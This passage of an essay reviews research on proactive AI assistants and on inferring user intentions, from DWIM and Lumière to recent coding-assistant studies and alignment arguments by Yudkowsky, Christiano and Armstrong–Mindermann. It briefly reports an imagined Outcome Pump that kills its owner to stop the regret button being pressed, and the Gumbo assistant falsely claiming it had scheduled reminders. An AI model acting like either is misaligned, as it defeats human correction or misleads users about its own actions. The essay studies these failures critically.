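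One of Shneiderman's demonstrations plotted about 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days officials had taken to decide on their treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, but many cases had taken much longer. The plot also contained unexpected lines of points, which the researchers at first took for a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found groups of young people whom the police had brought in on the same day on the same drug charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern a person might notice.

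Maes argued for *software agents*, programs that learn a person's interests and act on them without waiting for a command. Her lab's examples included Letizia, which analyzed the web pages a person visited and followed links ahead of them to find other pages they might like. She thought people would soon have more information and more tasks than they could handle, and would have to delegate some of the tasks, as a busy professor delegates work to students. She also doubted that Shneiderman's approach would work for the Web, because nobody could lay out on a screen everything in something so unstructured and constantly changing.

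Shneiderman and Maes were partly talking about different situations. Shneiderman's users were looking at the data and wanted to explore it, whereas Maes wanted to help users with things they had no time to look at. An agent that searches for web pages in the background also interrupts less than one that changes a document while the user is typing.

Shneiderman and Maes disagreed about the drawbacks of agents. In Horvitz's rule, C is the harm from a wrong guess. Shneiderman's objection also applies to right guesses, because a program that sometimes acts on its own is harder to predict, and users may no longer know which actions were theirs and which were the program's. This would make correct help less valuable and mistakes more harmful. Maes could answer that people already accept some unpredictability from human assistants because they can't do everything themselves.

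Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. During the debate, a colleague took pictures with it, and almost all were unusable because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman concluded that using an agent well takes some knowledge. He blamed himself for not explaining the camera, his colleague for using it wrongly, and the manufacturer for providing too little feedback. However, autofocus works well enough that most people prefer it to focusing by hand, so the incident doesn't settle the argument in his favor.

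Horvitz wanted to combine the two approaches. LookOut put its guess in an ordinary calendar form that the user could edit. He also warned against building complex reasoning into a program to make up for a poor design. The Office Assistant was arguably an example, since Microsoft built it partly because people couldn't find commands in Office's menus.

### Assistants that could read the code

When Shneiderman and Maes debated, no assistant could understand much of what a person was writing. Large language models later made it possible to test whether people would welcome uninvited help from an assistant that understood their work much better.

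In *Need Help?*, 65 students worked on programming tasks for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one that also volunteered suggestions. Both used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The proactive assistant waited until a student had been inactive for five seconds and left at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions, but it offered help immediately if the student's code produced an error.

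Each student tried one of three proactive versions. One offered suggestions, and another could also show how a suggestion would change the student's code. The third, "persistent" version shortened the wait from 20 seconds to five and offered five suggestions at a time instead of three.

| Proactive version | Increase in test cases passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
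| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with preview | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent suggestions | 12% | 47% |

The persistent version improved the students' results about as much as the version with previews, but fewer than half of them preferred it to ordinary chat. Several called it distracting or annoying. An employer who counted passed tests might think the interruptions worthwhile even if the person being interrupted did not. Horvitz's rule can't be used to settle this until somebody decides what counts as a benefit.

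These results give some support to Maes's side. One student said that the assistant "suggested things I didn't consider and didn't know to ask for", which a system that waits for questions can't easily do. But the proactive assistant had an advantage in the comparison, because it could read the student's code and the ordinary one could not. This extra information may explain some of the improvement. Testing an assistant that could read the code but spoke only when asked would have separated the effect of seeing the code from the effect of offering help unasked.

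In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Xia and colleagues looked more closely at the interruptions. They had 18 computer science students complete three tasks with three versions of an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4. One version responded only to requests. Another also acted on its own after certain events, sending messages or editing the code. The third did the same but showed what it was doing with a cursor and short status labels, and let students attach conversations to particular lines of code.

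On a seven-point scale of disruption, the students gave 1.56 to the version that waited for requests, 4.61 to the proactive version that didn't show its activity, and 3.78 to the proactive version with the cursor. The cursor may have helped, but the difference between the two proactive versions could easily be due to chance. Students took in each response from the proactive versions faster, in about 19 seconds compared with 35 for the version that waited, but they didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

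The study also gives some support to Shneiderman's concern about control. Students rated their awareness of the assistant's actions at 6.56 out of 7 with the version that waited for requests, compared with 4.17 with the proactive version that had no cursor. Some worried that they no longer understood the code well enough to maintain it. Others were happy to let the assistant write it while they concentrated on the overall design, much as Maes had hoped people would.

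The two proactive versions stepped in 398 times. Students made use of the help in 53 percent of cases and ignored or overlooked it in 35 percent. In the other 12 percent, they stopped to look at it, found it unhelpful, and dismissed or reversed it. How well an offer went depended heavily on the event that prompted it:

| Event | Why the assistant stepped in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Student pastes several lines of code | A step is probably complete | Students used the help 73% of the time |
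| Student writes a comment in the code | The comment may be a request | Students used the help 69% of the time, but some comments were private notes |
| Student runs the program | A step is probably complete | Students used the help 67% of the time |
| Student finishes a block of code | A step is probably complete | Students ignored about half of the offers |
| Student does nothing for 30 seconds | The student may be stuck | Students were often thinking hard and preferred to ask if they needed help |
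| Student keeps some code selected for 15 seconds | The student may want it explained | Some students selected code just to focus on it |

Pu and colleagues had included the pause because earlier research recommended interrupting people when their mental workload is low. They knew that an idle student might be thinking, so they made the assistant wait 30 seconds, but this wasn't enough to tell whether the student was thinking or stuck. GPT-4 could interpret the student's code far better than Lumière could interpret a spreadsheet, but this helped little because the code looks the same whether the student is thinking or stuck.

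The students also disagreed about whether they wanted help after a program error, which is a much clearer sign of trouble. Three welcomed it, while two opposed it because they feared it would introduce more errors and make the problem harder to find.

### Offers after a commit

Both experiments used students and tasks that the researchers had set. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied professional programmers doing their own work for five days in a code editor made by JetBrains, where two of the researchers were employed. Fifteen programmers completed the study. The assistant offered to improve their code on three occasions:

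| Occasion | Offers | Accepted | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer has just committed changes (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history) | 155 | 52% | Not the most common response |
| The programmer has given the AI an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| The programmer has just rejected an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Accepting an offer here meant only opening the suggestions, so the 52 percent acceptance rate doesn't measure how often the help was useful. Even if every accepted offer did some good, offers after a commit would be worthwhile only if the harm from an unwelcome offer was no more than about 1.1 times the benefit of a welcome one. After a rejected edit, the harm would have to be less than half the benefit.

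A programmer who rejects an edit probably hasn't got what they wanted yet, but may not want more help from the assistant that just failed. One participant compared offers of help at that point to advertising. After a commit, by contrast, the programmer has finished something and may already be thinking about its quality. Kuo and colleagues cite earlier research that found mental workload drops at such boundaries between tasks.

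The timing may not explain the whole difference, because the offers also differed. After a commit, the assistant proposed a review of finished work, while after a rejected edit it proposed more suggestions for a task in progress. The sample was also small, and the number of computers in use fell from 18 to 8 by the fifth day. Still, the result agrees with the students' preference for help after they had run their code. In both cases the assistant chose a good moment by detecting a simple event, which a program could also have done in the 1980s.

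Language models therefore seem to have improved the content of uninvited help more than its timing. But only 27 percent of the professionals rated the suggestions as reliable, and some complained that the assistant didn't understand why they had written the code as they had. Newer models have since surpassed the ones used in these trials, so the error rates may be out of date. A newer model would still have trouble telling from a pause in typing whether someone is thinking or stuck.

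### Learning when to stay silent

Some developers now train assistants to decide when not to make a suggestion. The code editor Cursor predicts a programmer's next change and displays it, and the programmer can press Tab to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trained the model on users' responses. In the paper's simplified example, the model earns 0.75 points for a suggestion the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one the user rejects, and gets nothing for making no suggestion. With these rewards, B is 0.75 and C is 0.25 in Horvitz's threshold, so the model learns to make a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent.

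That is far below the 80 percent in the earlier example, but a programmer can ignore one of these suggestions by continuing to type. According to the company, the new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, programmers accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that a program can learn to interrupt less without becoming less useful.

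Acceptance is only a rough measure of benefit. A programmer may always accept a suggested closing bracket but save almost no time, while a suggestion that is right only one time in five could save an hour. GitHub, which makes a similar tool called Copilot, found that focusing on acceptance rates could favor many short, simple suggestions. It therefore began to measure how much of the suggested code people kept as well, as it explains in *The road to better completions*.

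*PRISM* (2026) separately estimates the probability that a person needs help and the probability that they would accept it, two questions that the Office Assistant's letter prompt had treated as one. Its assistant speaks only if the second probability exceeds a threshold that depends on the first and on the costs of false alarms and missed opportunities. In benchmark tests, it produced fewer false alarms than simpler methods while catching the same share of cases where help was needed. Benchmarks can't show whether people would find it less annoying over months of work.

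Cursor's developers write that even a model with perfect knowledge and reasoning would sometimes lack the information to predict what a user will do next, and that it should then suggest nothing.

A program can also guess correctly what a person is trying to do and still be wrong to help. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) tested an assistant that advised people as they played a game. Four of the ten players complained about its interruptions, though players rarely objected to the advice itself. One said that the AI "was telling me the answer before I asked it". Such help might be welcome in a word processor, but someone playing a game may want to find the answer themselves.

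## How much background does inferring one person's intention require?

An assistant with thorough knowledge of a game can still give a player the answer too early because it has no information about why that person is playing. The background knowledge needed to infer an intention comes in several kinds, and a program can have a lot of one kind and almost none of another.

Suppose a manager sends a colleague a spreadsheet with the message "Please clean this up before the meeting." To do what she means, the colleague draws on five kinds of background:

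- *The domain.* The colleague knows what sorting and merging cells do, and what people usually mean by cleaning up a spreadsheet.
- *The person.* This manager dislikes colored cells and keeps her own notes in the last column.
- *The situation.* The meeting starts in ten minutes, and the finance director will be there.
- *The costs of error.* The wrong font hardly matters, but deleting a row that looks like a duplicate could remove a real payment.
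- *Shared human values.* Almost nobody would want the colleague to tidy up disappointing figures by inventing better ones. The manager didn't say so because it would not have occurred to her that she needed to.

Knowing what harm an error can do overlaps with knowing what people value, since an error is harmful only if somebody values what it damages. But a designer can record that a deletion is permanent without knowing why people keep files, so it is useful to treat the two separately.

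### What each interpreter had

DWIM, Lumière/Excel, the Office Assistant and the hidden experts in Lumière's Wizard of Oz study had very different mixtures of background:

| Background | DWIM | Lumière/Excel | Office 97 | Wizard of Oz experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Rules of Lisp and common typing errors | About 40 problems in Excel | Thousands of goals, modeled more simply | Expert knowledge of Excel |
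| Person | Names the user had recently used or mistyped | Competency profile and working speed | Nothing about competence | Whatever they could gather by watching |
| Situation | The expression that failed and where it failed | Recent actions and the state of the document, but not its subject | The current view and document, and the last few actions | The user's screen, but not the user's voice or task |
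| Costs of error | Fixed rules about when to ask, and UNDO | A threshold the user could adjust | No threshold for offering help | Their own judgment, which improved with practice |
| Shared human values | Only what the designers built into its rules | Only what the designers built into its rules | Only what the designers built into its rules | Those of any adult |

The main failures, including two invented examples used earlier, point to different gaps:

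| Failure | Main gap |
|---|---|
| DWIM could not notice that a programmer had typed ADD1 instead of SUB1 in a factorial function | Domain: what a factorial is |
| DWIM opened an editor when a user typed a caret | Domain: how people edited programs by then |
| In the `delete *$` story, the computer began deleting every file | Situation and costs of error |
| Lumière could not tell that Excel had plotted years as sales | Situation: what the numbers meant |
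| Office 97 offered help with letters to people who had written hundreds | Person: what the user already knew |
| The hidden experts led users away from their tasks | Situation: what the tasks were |

Shared values aren't the main thing missing in any of these cases. The `delete *$` story comes closest, since most people would hesitate before deleting everything.

The experts are the most informative case because they misread users' goals even though they knew Excel and knew as well as anyone that people dislike being distracted and wasting time. Sharing users' values was not enough to tell them what a particular user wanted. An expert who wrongly believes that someone wants a chart will send advice about charts, however much the expert wants to help.

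Most of what the experts lacked was knowledge of the situation. They could not hear the users thinking aloud, and a microphone might have prevented many of the wrong guesses. Horvitz and colleagues also saw a need for more evidence of this kind and explored eye tracking, since even a rough idea of where someone was looking would add to the evidence from the mouse and keyboard.

However, the study can't show that values were unnecessary, because all the experts shared them and there was no comparison group. Their values may have ruled out bad guesses before anyone noticed. For example, presumably no expert wondered whether a user was trying to ruin the spreadsheet, although many of the users' actions would have fitted that explanation.

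### What a request leaves out

Several writers have argued that interpreting even a simple request takes an enormous amount of background. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores claimed that people understand words and actions against a background of shared practices that nobody can spell out completely. If they were right, a designer could never finish writing a plan library or a set of rules like DWIM's. But their argument is mainly against trying to write the background down, and it doesn't settle how much a program could learn from examples.

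Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related argument about values in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He imagines the Outcome Pump, a device that brings about a chosen outcome by resetting time until it occurs. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so the owner instructs it to get her as far as possible from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

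Even if the owner forbids explosions, the mother might fall from a window and break her neck. The owner also cares about the mother's health, her state of mind and, to a lesser extent, the family dog that might die fetching a fireman. Each new condition rules out one bad outcome but leaves many others. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A human rescuer needs only a few words because they would never consider blowing up the building.

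The Outcome Pump has a regret button, and the device avoids any future in which its owner presses that button. In the story, it does this by dropping a burning beam on the owner before they can reach the button. DWIM's UNDO command was safer in this respect because nothing in DWIM's design rewarded it for stopping the user from typing UNDO.

The argument is much stronger for a device that can do almost anything than for the early help systems. DWIM could replace one name with another from a short list, and Lumière could display a help topic. Their designers ruled out disastrous ways to satisfy a request when they decided what the programs could do. A program that can delete files, spend money or write to strangers has many more ways to satisfy a request badly, and its designers can't inspect them all in advance.

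In a preface added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objects to people citing the essay as a claim that a superintelligent machine would find human values hard to understand or predict. He says it concerns how much information those values contain, which affects how hard it is to make a machine want the right things. The essay therefore supports the view that the background is large, but it isn't evidence that a capable program couldn't learn it. Even a program that had learned it and correctly inferred an intention would not necessarily act on that intention.

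### One undone chart, several explanations

Another argument is that the same recorded actions can fit different intentions. Suppose an Excel user makes a chart and immediately undoes it. The user may have changed their mind or pressed Undo by accident. An offer to restore the chart would be welcome if it was an accident, but a nuisance if they had changed their mind.

A human observer would wait to see whether the user made the chart again. But Paul Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, argues that no amount of watching is enough by itself. He imagines a program that has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He calls this the "easy" version of the problem because the program no longer has to gather data, and says it remains wide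 open.

Inferring intention remains difficult because people make mistakes. A program that has the table can predict the accidental Undo, but to help the user it must know that this action was a mistake and the others were not, so it needs a model of how people go wrong. Christiano points out that a program can't find this model by the usual test of whether it predicts behavior more accurately, because the table already predicts behavior perfectly. Asking the person doesn't fully solve the problem either. The table would already include the person's answers to every question, and people can be wrong about what they want.

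Christiano accepts that the problem is solvable in narrow domains where people act fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Correcting typing errors is a good example. DWIM's spelling formula amounts to a model in which people mean to type a real name but double, swap, drop or mistype a letter. Programmers rarely disagree about whether ITIMS was a mistake, but they could easily disagree about whether a colleague was mistaken to spend an afternoon improving a chart's fonts.

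Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a mathematical result. They describe a person with three symbols:

- π is the person's *policy*, meaning what they would do in every situation.
- R is their *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much they want it.
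- p is their *planner*, which turns wants into behavior. It contains all their skill, bias and clumsiness.

An explanation of the person's behavior is a pair, p and R, for which

p(R) = π

An observer can see a person's behavior, π, but has to infer both the reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and the planner p, which turns R into behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any π and any R, some planner produces π from R. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the person wants, and so is compatible with every R.

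For the undone chart, the possible explanations include these:

| Explanation | What the user wants | How the user acts |
|---|---|---|
| Change of mind | No chart | Does what they want |
| Slip | The chart | Usually does what they want, but pressed Undo by accident |
| Indifferent planner | Nothing in particular | Would take the same actions whatever they wanted |
| Reversed planner | The opposite of what they appear to want | Always acts as if they wanted the reverse |

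The last two sound absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule them out. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behavior. The indifferent planner contains that information and almost nothing else, so hardly any explanation can be shorter.

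The reversed planner is just as awkward. Take any sensible explanation, p and R, and reverse both parts. The new planner, −p, treats every reward function as its negative, so the two reversals cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The same behavior can come from a person who wants something and pursues it sensibly, or from one who wants the opposite and pursues it backward. The second explanation is only slightly longer, because it adds little more than two minus signs, so simplicity is not a basis for choosing between them.

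Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that sensible explanations are likely to be long, because they must describe where and how much a person's judgment fails. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's preferences would have to include such details. This part of the case is less secure, since they present it as a conjecture supported by arguments about human psychology, not by a proof.

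People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior, which they could not have learned from observation alone. This result shows that an interpreter needs some background beyond the behavior it observes, but not that it needs a great deal.

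In the case of the chart, the assumption that people's wants affect what they do rules out the indifferent planner, and the assumption that people don't systematically work against themselves rules out the reversed one. Both assumptions are modest. The remaining explanations are that the user had a change of mind or made a slip, and ordinary evidence can help decide between them. A user who makes the same chart again ten seconds later probably pressed Undo by accident.

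Lumière's designers had made an assumption of this kind, without calling it one, when they classed Undo as a sign that a command had produced an undesired effect. The assumption is usually reasonable, but it would have led Lumière to treat an accidental Undo as evidence of trouble with the chart.

Researchers can build a better account of human error into their programs. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues treat a person as someone who plans part of the way, acts, and then plans again. Their program can therefore infer a goal from actions that fail to achieve it. This approach also allows for some of the improvisation Suchman observed at the photocopier. It doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues supplied the assumption about how people plan. But it suggests that a fairly general assumption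 can be useful without a full description of human psychology.

### Getting by with less

DWIM is the best evidence that a program can sometimes infer intention with very little background, since it repaired programs without any information about what they were for. Users could also specify in advance what they meant, so that DWIM didn't have to infer it. According to *Automatic Error Correction*, a programmer could make L a synonym for LAMBDA, the word that begins a function definition. The synonym applied only where LAMBDA could appear, so the programmer could still use L as a variable name.

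DWIM could prompt the user for a fact it needed but lacked. For example, a misplaced parenthesis could leave the final T clause of a COND, which should run only if all the earlier tests fail, just outside the COND. DWIM could move the clause back inside, but by then it could not determine whether an earlier test had succeeded. Instead of relying on a better model of the program, it prompted the user, who knew the answer, to say whether to continue with the T clause.

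The Lumière researchers considered the same approach. They experimented with estimating the *value of information* by working out which unknown fact would most improve the program's decision if known. Suppose a user is equally likely to need help with charts or printing, and the program gains 1 point for giving the right help and loses 1 for giving the wrong help. Choosing at random gains nothing on average. Asking guarantees the right help, so it is worthwhile if the question itself takes away less than 1 point. Horvitz and colleagues observed that a program could "simply ask users about their goals and needs", though they designed Lumière/Excel to watch and wait for queries.

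Seth Herd applies a similar idea to far more powerful systems in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Herd argues that developers should aim for a system that follows instructions as the speaker intended them and checks before doing anything consequential, rather than one with human values. He calls this approach "do what I mean and check".

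Herd's system would learn what people tend to mean by what they say, which is a smaller task than learning everything they want. He compares it to a good employee who, when first asked for a report, says which report they will prepare, where they will get the information and when they will finish, so the boss can correct a misunderstanding before it matters. The employee wouldn't arrange a vacation for the boss without asking, even if they were sure the boss deep down wanted one.

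The vacation example is a good argument against a helper simply learning someone's values and acting on them. The employee has correctly inferred the boss's deeper want, but acting on it would still be wrong because the boss wants to make that decision. The players who disliked getting the answer too early had a similar complaint.

Herd also claims that language models already understand what people mean more than 90 percent of the time, but gives no source. Even if the figure is right, up to a tenth of instructions could go wrong without a check. In a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he writes that he is now less confident that the approach would be easy, but more confident that developers will try it.

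His proposal starts with an instruction, so "what I mean" has a fairly definite answer. The Office Assistant often had no instruction, so it had to infer what the user would like, which is closer to the problem Christiano describes.

### Can a program know when to check?

Even when there is an instruction, checking may bring back the problem it was supposed to avoid, because a system must already know something about what people mind to know which decisions to check. Herd's examples depend on this knowledge. His employee, asked to increase sales of one product, avoids a plan that would take customers from another because the boss might not want that. The employee asks about the vacation because the boss would probably dislike someone else deciding.

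A system could check every step with its user instead of inferring what the user meant. In a project with 400 steps, at 15 seconds a question, this would take 100 minutes of the user's time. The user would probably stop reading the questions after the first hundred harmless steps.

Another option is to ask the user before certain kinds of action that the designer specifies, such as deleting a file or spending money. DWIM used rules like these when it asked before changing the structure of an expression or repeating a calculation that might have lasting effects. To write such rules, a designer needs to know the domain and what is hard to reverse, but very little about the user.

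These rules work less well when a system can do many different things. If a system asks only before making permanent changes, it will ask before deleting temporary files, which almost nobody minds losing. But it will move the family photographs to another disk without asking, because the move is reversible, even though it could cause real distress if their owner thinks they are gone.

The system also has to decide what to say when it checks with the user. Any plan has more effects than a short question can list. If the employee asks, "Shall I cut the price of the first product by 20 percent?" the boss may agree without realizing that this will hurt sales of the second. The employee needs some idea of what the boss cares about to know that the question should mention the second product.

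The objection therefore shows that a system that checks with people still needs to know something about their values, but not that it needs complete knowledge of them. Suppose an unapproved step that the boss objects to is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary question. The system should then ask whenever the chance of an objection is above 1 percent. To do that, it needs a rough sense of what people might object to, and most of its questions can turn out to be unnecessary. To act without asking, it would have to predict the boss's decision, including how she would weigh one product against the other.

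Checking with the user is least useful when the user can't judge the answer, as with the students who accepted PL/C's repairs and still had programs that didn't work. A helper that understood their assignment could have explained why a repair was wrong, so more background would have helped them more than another question.

### A model of the whole person

In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) tested a program that has far more background about one person. Their *general user model* can learn from anything the person does on a computer. As the person types or clicks, the program takes screenshots, and an AI model describes what they show. A language model then writes statements about the person, each with a confidence from 1 to 10 and an estimate of how quickly the statement will go out of date.

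The program searches for related statements it has already stored and revises them. For example, it might have stored, with a confidence of 6, that the user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing. It then records, also with a confidence of 6, that the user sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It combines the two into a statement that the user is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes, and raises the confidence to 10.

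In the first evaluation, 18 people let the program process their last 200 emails and judged whether its statements were true. The researchers compared the full program with two simpler versions:

| Version | Statements judged accurate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the current email | 74% | Not measured |
| Also revises recent statements | 73% | 0.36 |
| Also searches all earlier statements | 76% | 0.17 |

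The Brier score measures how well confidence matches the truth. It is the average, over all statements, of the squared difference between the stated confidence, as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

The extra background greatly improved the confidence attached to the statements but didn't make them measurably more accurate. Participants also preferred the full version's statements in 62 percent of comparisons, against 46 and 42 percent for the simpler versions. This preference may matter more than accuracy, since a program can be accurate by producing only obvious statements.

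Even so, the score of 0.17 is only slightly better than the score of about 0.18 that a program would have got by giving every statement 76 percent confidence. Most of the error came from too little confidence in true statements, which is safer for an assistant than too much.

The researchers then built an assistant called Gumbo on top of the user model. It used Horvitz's rule for deciding whether to interrupt, and the language model estimated the benefits and drawbacks of interrupting from what it had recorded about the user. In principle, these estimates could replace numbers that designers of earlier systems had to guess or let users set with a slider. But Gumbo still made too many suggestions because it applied the rule to each one separately, without accounting for how many others the user was already getting. The researchers had to limit it to one suggestion a minute.

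Five people used Gumbo for five days, and on the first day it only observed them. They judged 79 percent of the sampled statements accurate. They rated 25 percent of its suggestions 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, and two of the five wanted to keep using it. One participant received a moving plan that accounted for their roommate, budget and move-in date. When another looked at a new research framework, Gumbo produced an outline in the format that participant normally used for new ideas, though the participant said, "I did not even tell this system anything."

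The richer background sometimes gave Gumbo a reason to do less. The user model had recorded that one participant enjoyed planning trips, so Gumbo offered a few ideas for the participant's honeymoon instead of the complete itinerary it could have produced. Lumière's competency profile could not have supported that decision, because a user's skill at a task doesn't show whether they enjoy it.

But the participants also described faults that Office 97 users would have recognized, and Shaikh and colleagues ask in a heading whether they had built "General Clippy Models". Gumbo suggested things that people had already finished or were already doing. Another 21 percent of its suggestions were on the right track but failed when it tried to carry them out. It told one participant that it had scheduled reminders, though it had no means of doing so. A better model of the participant would not have prevented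 that error, because the error was about what Gumbo itself could do.

The confidence figures were also worse than in the email study. The Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50 percent would have produced. Shaikh and colleagues still call the model calibrated because its errors again came from underconfidence. But an assistant that offers help only when such figures pass a threshold could easily fail to offer it when it should.

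These results are encouraging but weak evidence that more background leads to better help. All five participants were acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances, and nobody used a version of Gumbo without the user model for comparison. A capable language model might have produced some of the good suggestions from the current screen alone.

More data can also mislead. In the email study, the program read a phishing message and confidently inferred that the participant was interested in its subject. A person reading the same inbox would probably have recognized the fraud. A record of someone's screen also leaves out much of their life. One participant regretted that Gumbo had no access to what they did on their phone.

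Collecting this much background raises privacy problems that DWIM's lists of function names did not. One participant told the researchers, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing." Participants in the email study flagged 7 of 180 statements as violating their privacy, even though the program had a component for filtering out private information. In the screen study, that component wrongly classified a sensitive topic as acceptable to record because the participant had discussed it with other people. To filter out private information, the program needs some of the same knowledge about people that it is designed to collect.

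*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) presents a program that tries to predict what a person will do next on a computer. In one example, the user switches between a cricket match and a dashboard tracking a machine learning experiment. The program correctly predicts that the user will watch the match in full screen, leave it, and look at the charts. It then predicts that the user will move to a recommended video and its comments, but the user goes back to the match and then to the dashboard. Better predictions would make such a program more useful but would not solve Christiano's problem. Even correct predictions of every switch would not show whether the user considers the cricket a well-earned break or a distraction they would like help resisting.
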